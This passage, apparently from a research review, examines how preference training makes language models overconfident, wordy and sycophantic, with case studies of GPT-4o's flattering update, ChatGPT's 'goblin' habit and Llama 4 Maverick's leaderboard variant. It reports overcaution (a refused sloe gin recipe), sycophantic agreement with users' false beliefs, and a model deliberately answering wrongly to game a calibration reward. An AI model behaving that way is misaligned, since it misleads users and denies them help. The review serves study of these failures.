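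*Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh et al., 2024) also found a mismatch between how certain a model sounds and how certain it is. The study had GPT-4 judge political statements that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already rated, and scored how assertive its explanations sounded. The explanations remained highly assertive when the model's internal certainty was low, and people's impressions of assertiveness were only weakly related to that certainty. The study did not compare training stages, so it does not show which stage caused the mismatch.

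Hosking and colleagues offer the most direct link to raters' tastes, and they call it preliminary. At the same level of quality, raters found Llama 2 13B Chat more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B. Llama had gone through reinforcement learning on a large amount of human preference data. But the two models also differ in size, pretraining and fine-tuning. Cohere had fine-tuned Command on human preference scores too, so the comparison is between two ways of using human judgments and includes no model trained without them. In one published sample, Llama responded to a request for a sloe gin recipe by warning that making it might be illegal, and gave no recipe. So a model that raters find assertive on average can still be overcautious on particular questions.

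The comparison at least suggests that Command's answers could be as good as Llama's without sounding as sure, so quality doesn't require the extra assertiveness.

### Changing only the reward

Leng and colleagues went on to test whether the reward model's bias causes the overconfidence. They trained versions of Llama3-8B by PPO from the same starting point and, in some versions, had part of the prompts ask for a confidence score. One of these versions used the ordinary reward model. Another used the same reward model after extra training on answers with random confidence scores attached, with this loss:

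−log σ(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − log σ(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high))

The loss rewards high confidence on answers that raters chose and low confidence on answers that they rejected, so it needs no list of correct answers. A third version kept the ordinary reward model and changed the calculation. The researchers removed the confidence statement, scored the bare answer as r, and then used

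r + 2 · (r − average) · (s − 0.5)

where "average" is a running average of recent scores and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. An answer that scores one point above average gains 0.8 if the model claims 90% confidence. An answer one point below average loses 0.8 for the same claim.

The table gives results on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, when the model answered without reasoning step by step.

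| Training | Calibration error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 20.8% | 71.8% |
| Ordinary PPO, no confidence prompts | 17.3% | 76.4% |
| PPO with confidence prompts, ordinary reward model | 22.2% | 77.5% |
| PPO with confidence prompts, retrained reward model | 12.1% | 77.1% |
| PPO with confidence prompts, corrected calculation | 4.6% | 77.0% |

The third and fourth rows are the closest to a controlled ablation, because they share the same training prompts, algorithm and starting point and differ only in the reward model. Retraining the reward model cut calibration error almost by half and barely changed accuracy, which is good evidence that a reward model's preference for confidence passes to the assistant. The third row is also worse than the second, which fits the same explanation, because the biased reward model could score stated confidence only when the training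 prompts asked for it.

The corrections mostly made the model less sure overall. Before preference training, the chance that the model stated higher confidence in a correct answer than in a wrong one on this test was 0.59, where 0.5 would mean no relationship. After the two corrected versions of the training, it was 0.56 and 0.58. The model gave these confidence numbers on request, and the study doesn't show that the corrected models would hedge more when answering ordinary questions in prose.

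*LACIE* (2024) deals with tone more broadly, including implicit signals such as the level of detail or a made-up personal background. It used a second language model as a listener that decided whether to accept each answer. An answer was marked as preferred when its confidence matched its correctness, meaning that the listener accepted a right answer or rejected a wrong one. The model was then trained on these labels with DPO, and the share of accepted answers that were correct rose by an average of 18 percentage points. Because the labels came from a simulated listener and a list of correct answers, the experiment shows that better labels can reduce overconfidence, but not how much of the original overconfidence came from human labels.

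### Other reasons a model may sound sure

People who write supervised fine-tuning examples may teach models to sound confident before any rater compares two answers. The OpenAI comparison suggests that these examples are not the source of phrases such as "I'm certain", since the model with only supervised fine-tuning still used more hedges. But most confident answers contain no such phrase. Zhou and colleagues found that only 5% of answers to an ordinary question contained any expression of certainty or uncertainty. In an experiment with 25 people, participants relied on a plain statement nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on one that claimed certainty. When the statement was hedged, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. A model that learned from short, plain examples would therefore sound sure without claiming certainty. Counting hedges and claims of certainty would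 not detect this, because plain statements are neither.

In both the labels and the scores of the OpenAssistant reward model, plain statements did best and hedges did worst. This suggests that preference optimization mainly teaches a model to drop its hedges, and that phrases such as "I'm certain" become common only when a prompt requires the model to state its confidence, as the researchers' prompts did.

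Raters may also have a good reason to dislike hedges. The feature that loses 14 points in HH-RLHF combines expressing uncertainty with deflecting the question, and someone who asked for help is right to prefer an answer. Hosking and colleagues' cautious instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. They excluded refusals when they compared error rates, but a cautious answer can be unhelpful without refusing. When a user asked about sloe gin, Command said it knew little about it and explained how regular gin is made. Answers like this could explain some of the correlation between assertiveness and quality.

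That explanation can't account for the reward models' behavior in the tests by Fein and colleagues, where the hedged and plain versions gave the same answer. Both accounts could be true. Raters may reject hedges because most of them accompany a missing answer, and the reward model may then penalize the words "I'm not entirely sure" wherever they appear. A developer could test this by collecting comparisons in which the hedged response gives a full answer and the plain one is sometimes wrong. Zhou and colleagues also suggest training annotators to notice the bias, and they warn that simply swapping labels might introduce other biases.

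Finally, a model can learn to guess even when human taste plays no part in its training. If training gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", guessing can raise the score but never lower it. If a wrong answer instead loses c points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds c/(1 + c), which is 50% for c = 1 and 75% for c = 3. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) studies rewards that depend on both correctness and stated confidence. The trained models tended to be overconfident or underconfident, depending on the reward settings. Worse, under some rewards a model could gain by deliberately answering wrongly so that its low confidence would match the result.

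## Do raters' tastes make models wordy and flattering?

Preference training tends to remove hedges, but it still usually makes answers longer. Researchers who noticed the added length mostly dismissed it as a side effect of PPO. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of PPO's apparent benefit came from length alone.

One study trained a reward model on each of three public datasets, then used it to train a fine-tuned Llama-7B, an early Meta model, with PPO. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to general questions. In Stack, upvotes on a technical question-and-answer site determined which answer was preferred. In RLCD, a language model was told to write a good and a bad answer to each prompt, so no person judged them. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens with WebGPT, from 203 to 257 with Stack and from 59 to 94 with RLCD.

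To separate length from other improvements, they sorted the answers from before and after PPO into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward within each bin. If PPO improved answers in ways other than length, the average reward within bins would rise. On WebGPT the overall reward rose by 0.82, but the rise within bins was 0.02, or 2% of the total. The rise within bins made up 27% of the total on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where answers were already close to the maximum length.

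The 2% is a rough figure because few WebGPT answers from before PPO were as long as those from after it, leaving little to compare within each length bin. When the researchers raised the penalty strength β from 0.04 to 0.12, the answers stayed closer to their original length and the share rose to 15%, but most of the gain still came from writing more.

### A reward for length and nothing else

Longer answers may also be more useful. To test what length contributes, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that only counts tokens:

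reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

The reward is highest when an answer has exactly L tokens, and L was 156 for WebGPT. A group of OpenAI models, prompted to imitate human raters, compared each method's answers with answers from the model before PPO. The table gives the share of comparisons each method won and the average length of its answers in tokens.

| Dataset | PPO with a reward model | PPO with the length formula | Longest of eight drafts, no PPO |
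|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% (230) | 56% (118) | 48% (141) |
| Stack | 58% (257) | 59% (252) | 57% (249) |
| RLCD | 63% (94) | 64% (98) | 52% (117) |

The length formula did about as well as a reward model trained on tens of thousands of comparisons. The judges may favor long answers, but that can't fully explain the result, because on WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight drafts gave longer answers than the formula did and won less often. Training on length must therefore have changed something else. The researchers suspect this was due to the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Repetition and padding would take the model far from its usual text, so adding description may be the easier way to reach the target length. Without the penalty, answers on WebGPT and RLCD grew to more than 160 tokens and won only 53% and 51% of comparisons.

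The result is better evidence about the test than about human judgment, because a win rate from AI judges could not show whether a model had learned what raters value or had learned to write more.

### How a slight preference becomes a strong one

The comparisons themselves favor longer answers only mildly. In the next table, the second column shows how often the longer answer won. The other columns show how closely a reward model's scores tracked length among eight answers to the same prompt, first with the original data and then with balanced data. The researchers balanced the data by dropping comparisons until longer answers won no more often than shorter ones.

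| Dataset | Longer answer won | Correlation of score with length | Correlation after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | −0.09 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Raters' preference for longer answers is weakest in the WebGPT data, but the reward model trained on it depends on length most. That model picked the raters' choice only 61.5% of the time, so it had learned little else. Singhal and colleagues tracked each comparison through training and found that the reward model's confidence stayed low on most of them. Where its confidence was high, it was usually following length, including in most of the cases where it was confident and wrong. When the real reasons for a choice are hard to learn, a feature that is easy to learn and predicts the choice slightly more than half the time can dominate the score.

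PPO then strengthens the preference, as in the earlier example of warm replies. If a reward model had learned exactly WebGPT's 55.7% preference for longer answers, an ideal model trained against it at β = 0.04 would go from writing the longer of two answers half the time to writing it more than 99% of the time.

On Stack, PPO with a reward model trained on length-balanced data gave answers averaging 148 tokens, down from 203 before PPO, and these answers beat ordinary PPO's in 57% of comparisons. Balancing failed on the other two datasets. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation with length hardly changed, presumably because longer answers also differed from shorter ones in other ways that predicted the winner.

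Changing the training method, as well as the labels, can make answers shorter. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO's loss is sensitive to length, and reports that a modified loss made answers 10% to 40% shorter while improving performance. In Nvidia's experiment with one preference dataset, DPO shortened the assistant's answers and REINFORCE lengthened them, which also suggests that the algorithm matters.

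### Three sets of human votes on the same traits

Length is only one of 40 traits that Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, compare across datasets. They took about 8,000 to 10,000 comparisons from each of three sources: PRISM, Chatbot Arena and MultiPref, where two experts and two non-experts judged every pair. For each trait, the AI model Gemini 2.5 Flash marked which of two responses showed more of it, or marked no difference. The researchers then calculated a strength score:

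strength = (2a − 1) × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the AI model detected a difference in the trait, and *a* is the share of those pairs in which the rater chose the response with more of it. Strength is the share of all pairs in which the response with more of the trait won, minus the share in which it lost, so it runs from −1 to 1. Wordiness has a strength of 0.34 in MultiPref. Out of 100 pairs, the wordier response won about 65 and lost about 31, and the AI model detected no difference in the other four.

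The table gives strength, with the value of a in brackets.

| The response … | MultiPref | PRISM | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| is wordier | 0.34 (68%) | 0.26 (64%) | 0.16 (58%) |
| is more polite | 0.14 (71%) | 0.15 (63%) | 0.01 (51%) |
| compliments the user's question | 0.06 (74%) | 0.01 (58%) | 0.02 (57%) |
| agrees more with the user | 0.00 (52%) | 0.01 (56%) | 0.04 (66%) |
| agrees although the user is wrong | −0.01 (32%) | 0.00 (46%) | 0.02 (65%) |

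All three groups of raters chose wordier responses, but Arena voters did so least and had almost no preference for politeness. In the 14% of MultiPref pairs where one response was more complimentary, raters chose it 74% of the time, a higher rate than for wordier responses. The trait's strength is only 0.06 because the responses differed in this way in so few pairs. A developer who looked only at strength might ignore a trait that training could still pick up from those pairs.

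The scores are correlational, and unlike Movva and colleagues' estimates, they don't control for length, so part of the preference for polite answers may be a preference for long ones. The politeness scores are also less reliable than the wordiness scores because they depend more on which AI model does the scoring. When the researchers compared Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash rated Gemini 2.5 Pro as more polite (0.47), while Claude Haiku 4.5 rated it as less polite (−0.22). Their wordiness scores for it were 0.74 and 0.75.

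The preference for wordy responses also depends somewhat on who is judging. In MultiPref, its strength was 0.30 and 0.32 in two sets of expert judgments, 0.37 in both sets of non-expert judgments, and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo, so replacing people with an AI judge would not have reduced it.

An updated version of the paper uses the same score to compare newer assistants with GPT-4o on 500 Arena prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro was much wordier (0.59) and Claude Opus 4.7 was about the same (0.09). OpenAI's chat models went from 0.23 for GPT-5 to −0.85 for GPT-5.1, which gave a shorter answer than GPT-4o more than nine times in ten. A change that large between two releases probably reflects a decision by the company rather than a change in raters' tastes. Companies can evidently keep answers short, so preference training doesn't have to make models wordy.

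### Do raters prefer agreement?

In the table, Arena voters favored responses that agreed with a user who was wrong, while MultiPref's raters rejected them. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse a user's view at the expense of accuracy. It became widely known in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was too flattering. Sharma, Tong and colleagues had already looked for its source in the labels in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023).

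"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 features, then fitted a regression on those features to predict which response raters chose. The regression was right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors. But no feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and raters also tended to prefer truthful responses.

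A second experiment used 266 common misconceptions. In each prompt, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. The researchers compared a sycophantic response, which argued persuasively for the misconception, with a bare correction and a correction with an explanation. The reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant, preferred the sycophantic response to the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred the explained correction to the sycophantic response, but for the most believable misconceptions it chose the sycophantic one 45% of the time. Crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, also preferred the explained correction overall, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognize.

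The 95% figure probably overstates the preference for agreement. The bare corrections gave no details, while each sycophantic response was the best of 4,096 drafts as scored by another reward model. Some of the gap may reflect a preference for fuller answers, the same bias that made Singhal and colleagues' models wordy. The 45% figure is better evidence of a preference for agreement because both responses gave reasons.

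Sharma and colleagues then measured three forms of sycophancy while optimizing against Claude 2's reward model: praising a text more when the user likes it, changing a factual answer to fit the user's guess, and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. Picking the best of up to 32 drafts reduced the changed answers and the repeated mistakes. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the biased praise and the repeated mistakes increased. Optimizing against the same reward model could therefore make the repeated mistakes more or less common, depending on the starting model, the prompts and the method of optimization.

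All three forms of sycophancy were present before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining or supervised fine-tuning must have contributed. But if the reward model had strongly penalized sycophancy, reinforcement learning should have removed it, and it did not. The researchers also made a less sycophantic version of the reward model by placing a request for truthful answers before each conversation it scored. Selecting drafts with this version consistently gave less sycophantic answers.

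### When optimization increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when preference optimization makes a model more sycophantic. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and divide the model's possible answers into those that agree and those that correct the user. The ideal solution from earlier multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(r/β). Adding up the answers in each group gives

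odds of agreeing after training = odds before × M(agree) / M(correct)

where M is the average of exp(r/β) over the answers in a group, weighted by how often the starting model writes them. (Their paper uses β for the inverse of the penalty strength.) Sycophancy increases exactly when M(agree) is larger than M(correct). If the starting model never agrees with the false belief, the odds are zero and training has nothing to amplify.

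With a strong penalty, the effect of training depends on whether agreeing answers or corrections have the higher average reward. With a weak penalty, a few answers with very high scores can decide it. Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time. Every correction gets a reward of 1. Nine in ten agreeing answers get 0, and the tenth, an unusually charming one, gets 2. Agreeing answers average only 0.2, so with a penalty of β = 1, training lowers their share from 20% to 13%. At β = 0.25, the same scores raise it to 58%. Mild optimization can therefore reduce sycophancy while stronger optimization increases it, even with the same labels and reward model.

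Shapira and colleagues trace the rewards to comparisons in which a rater chooses between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. Comparing two agreeing answers can't show whether agreement should score higher than correction. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices, agreement gets the higher average reward exactly when the average log-odds of raters choosing it over a correction is positive.

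That average can rank answers differently from a vote count. Suppose raters compare ten agreeing answers with one correction. They choose nine of the agreeing answers 55% of the time each, and the tenth, which is offensively wrong, 10% of the time. Agreement wins 50.5% of all votes. But the nine narrow wins add 9 × 0.20 = 1.8 to agreement's total log-odds and the one heavy loss subtracts 2.2, so corrections get the higher average reward.

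To see how often real reward models favor agreement, the researchers wrote prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. When the researchers picked the best of several drafts from a different model, sycophancy increased with the number of drafts on those prompts and decreased on the others. This supports the theory's account of how reward affects behavior. The researchers did not change any human labels, so the theory's account of how raters affect reward rests on the mathematics, which assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can represent any preference.

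The theory also gives a remedy, which is to subtract β · ln(M(agree)/M(correct)) from the reward of every agreeing answer whenever that number is positive. This keeps the share of agreeing answers at its starting level. In the example at β = 0.25, the penalty is about 0.43. Shapira and colleagues have not tested this in training, and it requires a reliable way to detect agreement with a user's false belief, which is often only implied.

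They also conjecture that raters reward agreement more when judging answers to their own questions, because they may share the mistake in the question. Feedback Forensics offers mixed support. Arena voters, who wrote their own prompts, chose the response that agreed with a mistaken user 65% of the time, compared with 32% in MultiPref. But PRISM's participants also wrote their own prompts, and they chose the agreeing response only 46% of the time. Pairs offering this choice made up 5% or less of each dataset, and the datasets differ in many other ways.

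### Deference that comes before preference training

Bhalla and colleagues found that their model was already flattering before DPO, and that the comparisons contained little that could have taught it to flatter. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tests 13 versions of open models to find where flattery originates, from pretrained networks through supervised fine-tuning and DPO to the released assistants.

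Earlier studies disagreed about whether pretrained models are sycophantic, partly because they counted how often a model changed its answer. That depends on how sure the model was as well as on how much the user influenced it. Suppose one model favors the right option by 3 units of log-odds and a user's wrong claim lowers this by 2, so the model keeps its answer. Another favors the right option by 1 unit and the same claim lowers this by 1.5, so it switches, although the claim moved it less. Yao and colleagues therefore used multiple-choice questions and measured both the model's initial preference and how much the user's claim shifted it.

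The study found that deference to sources began in pretraining, while giving in to pushback came largely from post-training. Every pretrained model gave weight to a claim placed in the prompt, and more weight if it came from a professor than from an unreliable source. Post-training changed the size of these effects but not the order of the sources. Pretrained models mostly kept their answer when a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every post-trained version abandoned correct answers more often than its pretrained model did, at every level of initial confidence. If the user also named another option, most post-trained versions gave up high-confidence answers nearly as often as low-confidence ones.

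Two of the post-trained versions had been through supervised fine-tuning but not DPO, so their habit of giving way can't have come from DPO on preference comparisons. The example answers used in fine-tuning are a more likely source, since conversations in which an assistant apologizes and corrects itself could teach a model to do so whenever a user objects. A developer who removed every vote for agreement from the comparisons would still start preference optimization with a model that backs down.

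These tests cover only part of what people mean by flattery. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, identify five ways researchers measure sycophancy and point out that the research does not evaluate how people perceive it. A multiple-choice test can show that a model defers to a professor, but not whether it compliments the user's question. MultiPref's raters rewarded such compliments 74% of the time.

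## What have accidents in deployed products shown?

ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o more flattering. Only the company can see the data behind such an update, so outsiders depend on its account of what changed.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that this behavior was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model.

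OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes in the update, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. Unlike hired raters, people who press these buttons choose when to give a rating, usually see only one answer, and are judging a reply to their own question.

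OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It has not published the weights of its signals, but an invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.3 lower than a plain one, and the thumbs signal scores it 0.5 higher. With all the weight on the main signal and a penalty strength β of 0.1, an ideal model that starts out flattering half the time would end up flattering about 5% of the time. If the developer splits the weight equally between the two signals, flattery scores 0.1 higher overall and the share rises to 73%, even though the main signal's scores haven't changed.

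The company's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. It also describes thumbs ratings as a regular part of training, so it is unclear how much more they counted in this update than in previous ones. The post mentions adjustments meant to make the model's default personality more intuitive, which could also have made it more flattering.

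OpenAI's tests before the release missed the problem. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new model and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had reacted well.

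The A/B test was a poor check on this change because its measures included thumbs ratings and users' choices between two answers. If users tend to reward agreement, a model trained on their ratings will also do well in a test that counts their ratings. Bansal and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained and evaluated with the same kind of judgment.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. It says that each change looked beneficial by itself, but a change could still have made the model more flattering without any test detecting it. Because the company restored the whole earlier model, the rollback shows only that something in the update caused the behavior. The thumbs signal is a plausible cause, especially since laboratory studies have found that reward models sometimes favor agreement, but OpenAI doesn't report a controlled test of the update without that signal.

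### Goblins from the "Nerdy" personality

A year later, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced a much narrower habit in more detail. It reports that after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often and "gremlin" 52% more often, mostly in metaphors. The increase didn't seem alarming until GPT-5.4, when users and employees noticed a larger one.

The increase was concentrated among people who had selected "Nerdy", one of several personalities that ChatGPT offered. Its system prompt described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so Nerdy responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. Some of this difference could come from the prompt, or from the kind of person who selects such a personality, rather than from training.

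To look for a cause in training, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers to the same task that the model had written during reinforcement learning, some with goblins or gremlins and some without. One reward signal, designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, scored the answers with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined. The company doesn't report how much higher the scores were. Answers that mention goblins are probably also more playful in other ways, so the signal may have been rewarding playfulness in general, but training would still make goblins more common.

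OpenAI applied this reward only with the Nerdy prompt, but mentions of goblins also increased by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. Suppose goblins appear in one in 100 Nerdy answers and one in 7,800 others. If training doubles the first rate, it also roughly doubles the second. Goblins remain rare in ordinary answers, but there are so many of those answers that many more people see goblins.

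The habit could then pass from one model to the next through supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI describes the chain as follows:

1. The Nerdy reward favors playful answers, some of which mention creatures.
2. Reinforcement learning makes the model write more answers of this kind.
3. Developers reuse some of the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
4. A model that trains on these examples becomes still more likely to mention creatures.

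GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. Its training had started before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Further investigation also turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

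OpenAI doesn't say whether the Nerdy reward was active while it trained GPT-5.5, so the reused examples may not be the only source of the model's goblin habit. It also doesn't report training a copy without those examples. Bhalla and colleagues showed that planted examples can produce such a habit, but they changed both the supervised fine-tuning data and the preference data, so their result doesn't separate the effects of the two either.

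In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins less often. The drop supports the link with the prompt but doesn't test the training explanation, because the model's weights could have stayed the same. OpenAI also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data, which should affect later models. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, it added an instruction to avoid goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they were clearly relevant to the user's request. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction.

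The evidence is still stronger than in the GPT-4o case, because OpenAI compared answers to the same task and tracked the habit during training. It is unclear how the Nerdy reward worked, because OpenAI doesn't say who or what produced the scores. If people or an AI judge scored the answers for playfulness, they could easily have taken a mention of a goblin as a sign of it, and the wording of their instructions would matter.

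### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta deliberately made two different versions of Llama 4 Maverick. It released the model on April 5, 2025, with weights that anyone could download, and users soon noticed that the version on LMArena behaved differently. Meta's launch announcement had advertised the LMArena version's score of 1417 and called it an "experimental chat version". LMArena responded that Meta should have made clearer that this was a customized model "to optimize for human preference". The software developer Simon Willison (2025) copied both the announcement and LMArena's statement to his weblog.

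LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons involving this version. Findeis and colleagues gave the same prompts to the released model and had an AI model judge which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait. They measured each difference with the strength score described earlier, which runs from −1 to 1. The LMArena version scored 0.97 for wordiness, so it gave the wordier answer to at least 97% of prompts. It scored 0.96 for bold and italic text, 0.95 for an enthusiastic tone and 0.94 for personal pronouns such as "I" and "you". Its language was less formal (−0.37), and it followed requested formats slightly less strictly (−0.14).

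These differences resemble the preferences of LMArena's voters, which the researchers had measured on votes from the summer of 2024.

| The response … | Voters' preference | LMArena version compared with the released model |
|---|---|---|
| is wordier | 0.16 | 0.97 |
| is more concise | −0.09 | −0.75 |
| has a more avoidant tone | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| admits limits or uncertainty more | −0.05 | −0.03 |

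Voters only mildly prefer wordier answers, but the models differ in wordiness in almost every pair. The last two differences are small, perhaps because both versions rarely avoid a question or admit uncertainty, so few pairs could show a difference.

The resemblance doesn't prove that training on votes produced the style. Meta hasn't said what data or method it used, and a different system prompt could account for part of the gap. According to heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta described the model as a chat-optimized version and said it experiments with many variants. The model's name on LMArena included "Experimental", but nothing there indicated that the results did not apply to the downloadable model. LMArena's rules did not forbid customized models at the time, but it changed its policy afterwards.

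The rankings roughly show how much the customization helped. LMArena's Style Control setting tries to separate the quality of an answer from its presentation. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reports that the customized version fell from second to fifth place with that setting on. LMArena then added the released model to its leaderboard, where a user found it in 32nd place on April 11, according to a post quoted in *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. If formatting and length were the customized version's only advantage, Style Control should have lowered it much further. Voters may also have liked its enthusiasm, which Style Control could easily miss, or its answers may have been better in substance.

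Meta released a more concise and formal model to the public than the one it submitted to leaderboard voters, so its training could produce styles other than the one that wins votes. But when a leaderboard depends on one group's votes, a company has a reason to train for that group's taste, even if it would choose a different style for its other users.

### Does "delve" come from the raters' English?

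The fourth episode began in 2024, when readers noticed that certain words had become much more common in published writing. Willison (2024) reports, for example, that medical research articles used "delve" 10 to 100 times more often than a few years before. He also summarizes a theory by the journalist Alex Hern. AI companies often hire raters in countries such as Nigeria, where many people speak excellent English and wages are low. If "delve" is common in Nigerian business English, raters there might prefer answers that contain it, and the model would learn to use it.

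No company has described a change that could serve as a natural experiment, so researchers have had to test the theory indirectly. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, first searched 26.7 million biomedical abstracts in PubMed for words that became more common between 2020 and 2024 without an obvious cause such as a new disease. They kept the 21 that GPT-3.5 also used more often than human authors when it wrote abstracts. The list includes "delves", "underscores" and "surpasses".

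To test whether a regional variety of English was the source, they looked for these words in the International Corpus of English, a collection of texts from many countries. The words were not especially common in any variety. This is weak evidence against Hern's theory, because the corpus has only about a million words for most varieties, and a rare word may occur just a few times in a sample that small.

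Juzek and Ward also recruited 201 people in India to choose between two versions of an abstract, one with several of the words and one without. Overall, the raters showed no significant preference. When the first sentence contained "delve", about 58% chose the version without the words. Juzek and Ward suspect that some raters already associated "delve" with chatbots. If so, the result is weak evidence of what raters preferred in 2022, before the word became notorious. Forcing GPT-3.5 to insert particular words may also have made the abstracts containing them worse.

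Juzek and Ward's follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), avoided both problems. They had two versions of Llama 3.2, the pretrained model and the post-trained Llama 3.2 Instruct, continue nearly 10,000 abstracts from 2020. The instruct model used "underscore" about 125 times per million words, compared with about 4 for the pretrained model. It used "nuanced" 84 times as often, but that ratio is unreliable because the pretrained model wrote the word only about once. Of 32 words that other researchers had linked to AI writing, 28 were more common in the instruct model's text.

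Since Llama's post-training included both supervised fine-tuning and DPO, this comparison can't show which stage added the words. To test the link to human taste, Juzek and Ward had Llama 3.2 Instruct write many versions of 50 abstracts and selected 30 pairs of about equal length, with many more of the favored words in one version than in the other. They excluded every version containing any of the 21 words from the earlier study, so the experiment did not test "delve" itself. They recruited 400 people from Global South countries where English is widely used, 90% of them in Africa.

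The raters preferred the version with more of the favored words 52.4% of the time. With about 4,000 ratings, the difference from an even split is statistically significant. By the earlier formula, even this slight preference could multiply the odds of the favored version by about 2.6 at a penalty strength β of 0.1. That is much less than the 29-fold increase in "underscore", so either the actual penalty was weaker or other parts of post-training contributed. The two versions of an abstract may also have differed in sentence structure or other ways the researchers didn't notice.

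Raters chose the favored version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Like "delve", the word may have started to put people off.

Neither study shows that the raters' country matters, because neither had a comparison group from another country. Juzek and Ward say they can't separate the effects of region, dialect, age and the task itself. Raters tend to be young, and nearly all the words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, so the raters may simply share the taste of a younger generation.

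Another possibility is that people who read unfamiliar text quickly treat certain words as a sign of quality. The experiment probably understates this effect, since the researchers excluded nearly half the participants, many for failing attention checks or answering too fast. A company that pays by the task may keep the ratings of people like these. To test Hern's theory directly, researchers could give the same pairs to raters in Nigeria and Britain under the same time limit, train one model on each group's choices, and count how often each model uses those words.

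## Can a trait be traced to individual comparisons?

OpenAI could search its training data for goblins because the habit involved a specific word. Most traits, such as being overcautious or long-winded, have no such word, so a text search can't find the comparisons that caused them. Data attribution instead estimates how much each training example contributed to a given behavior, whatever the example contains.

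### Removing one example and training again

The ideal test is to remove one comparison from the dataset, retrain the model from the same starting point, and measure how much its behavior changes. The post-training data for OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, contains 378,341 preference comparisons, and testing each one would take a separate training run. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, call this kind of test computationally infeasible.

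Even with unlimited computing power, the effect of one comparison would be hard to measure, because it is usually smaller than the random difference between two training runs on the same data. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that the rate of an unwanted behavior in one model rose from 8.8% to 27.8% when researchers removed one of 1,200 training examples, and attributes the jump to random variation between runs. Measuring the effect of that example would have required many training runs with it and many without it.

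### Estimating the result without training

Influence functions, which come from statistics, estimate what would happen if an example counted slightly more or less in training. The influence of example i on a quantity f is

influence = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓᵢ(θ*)

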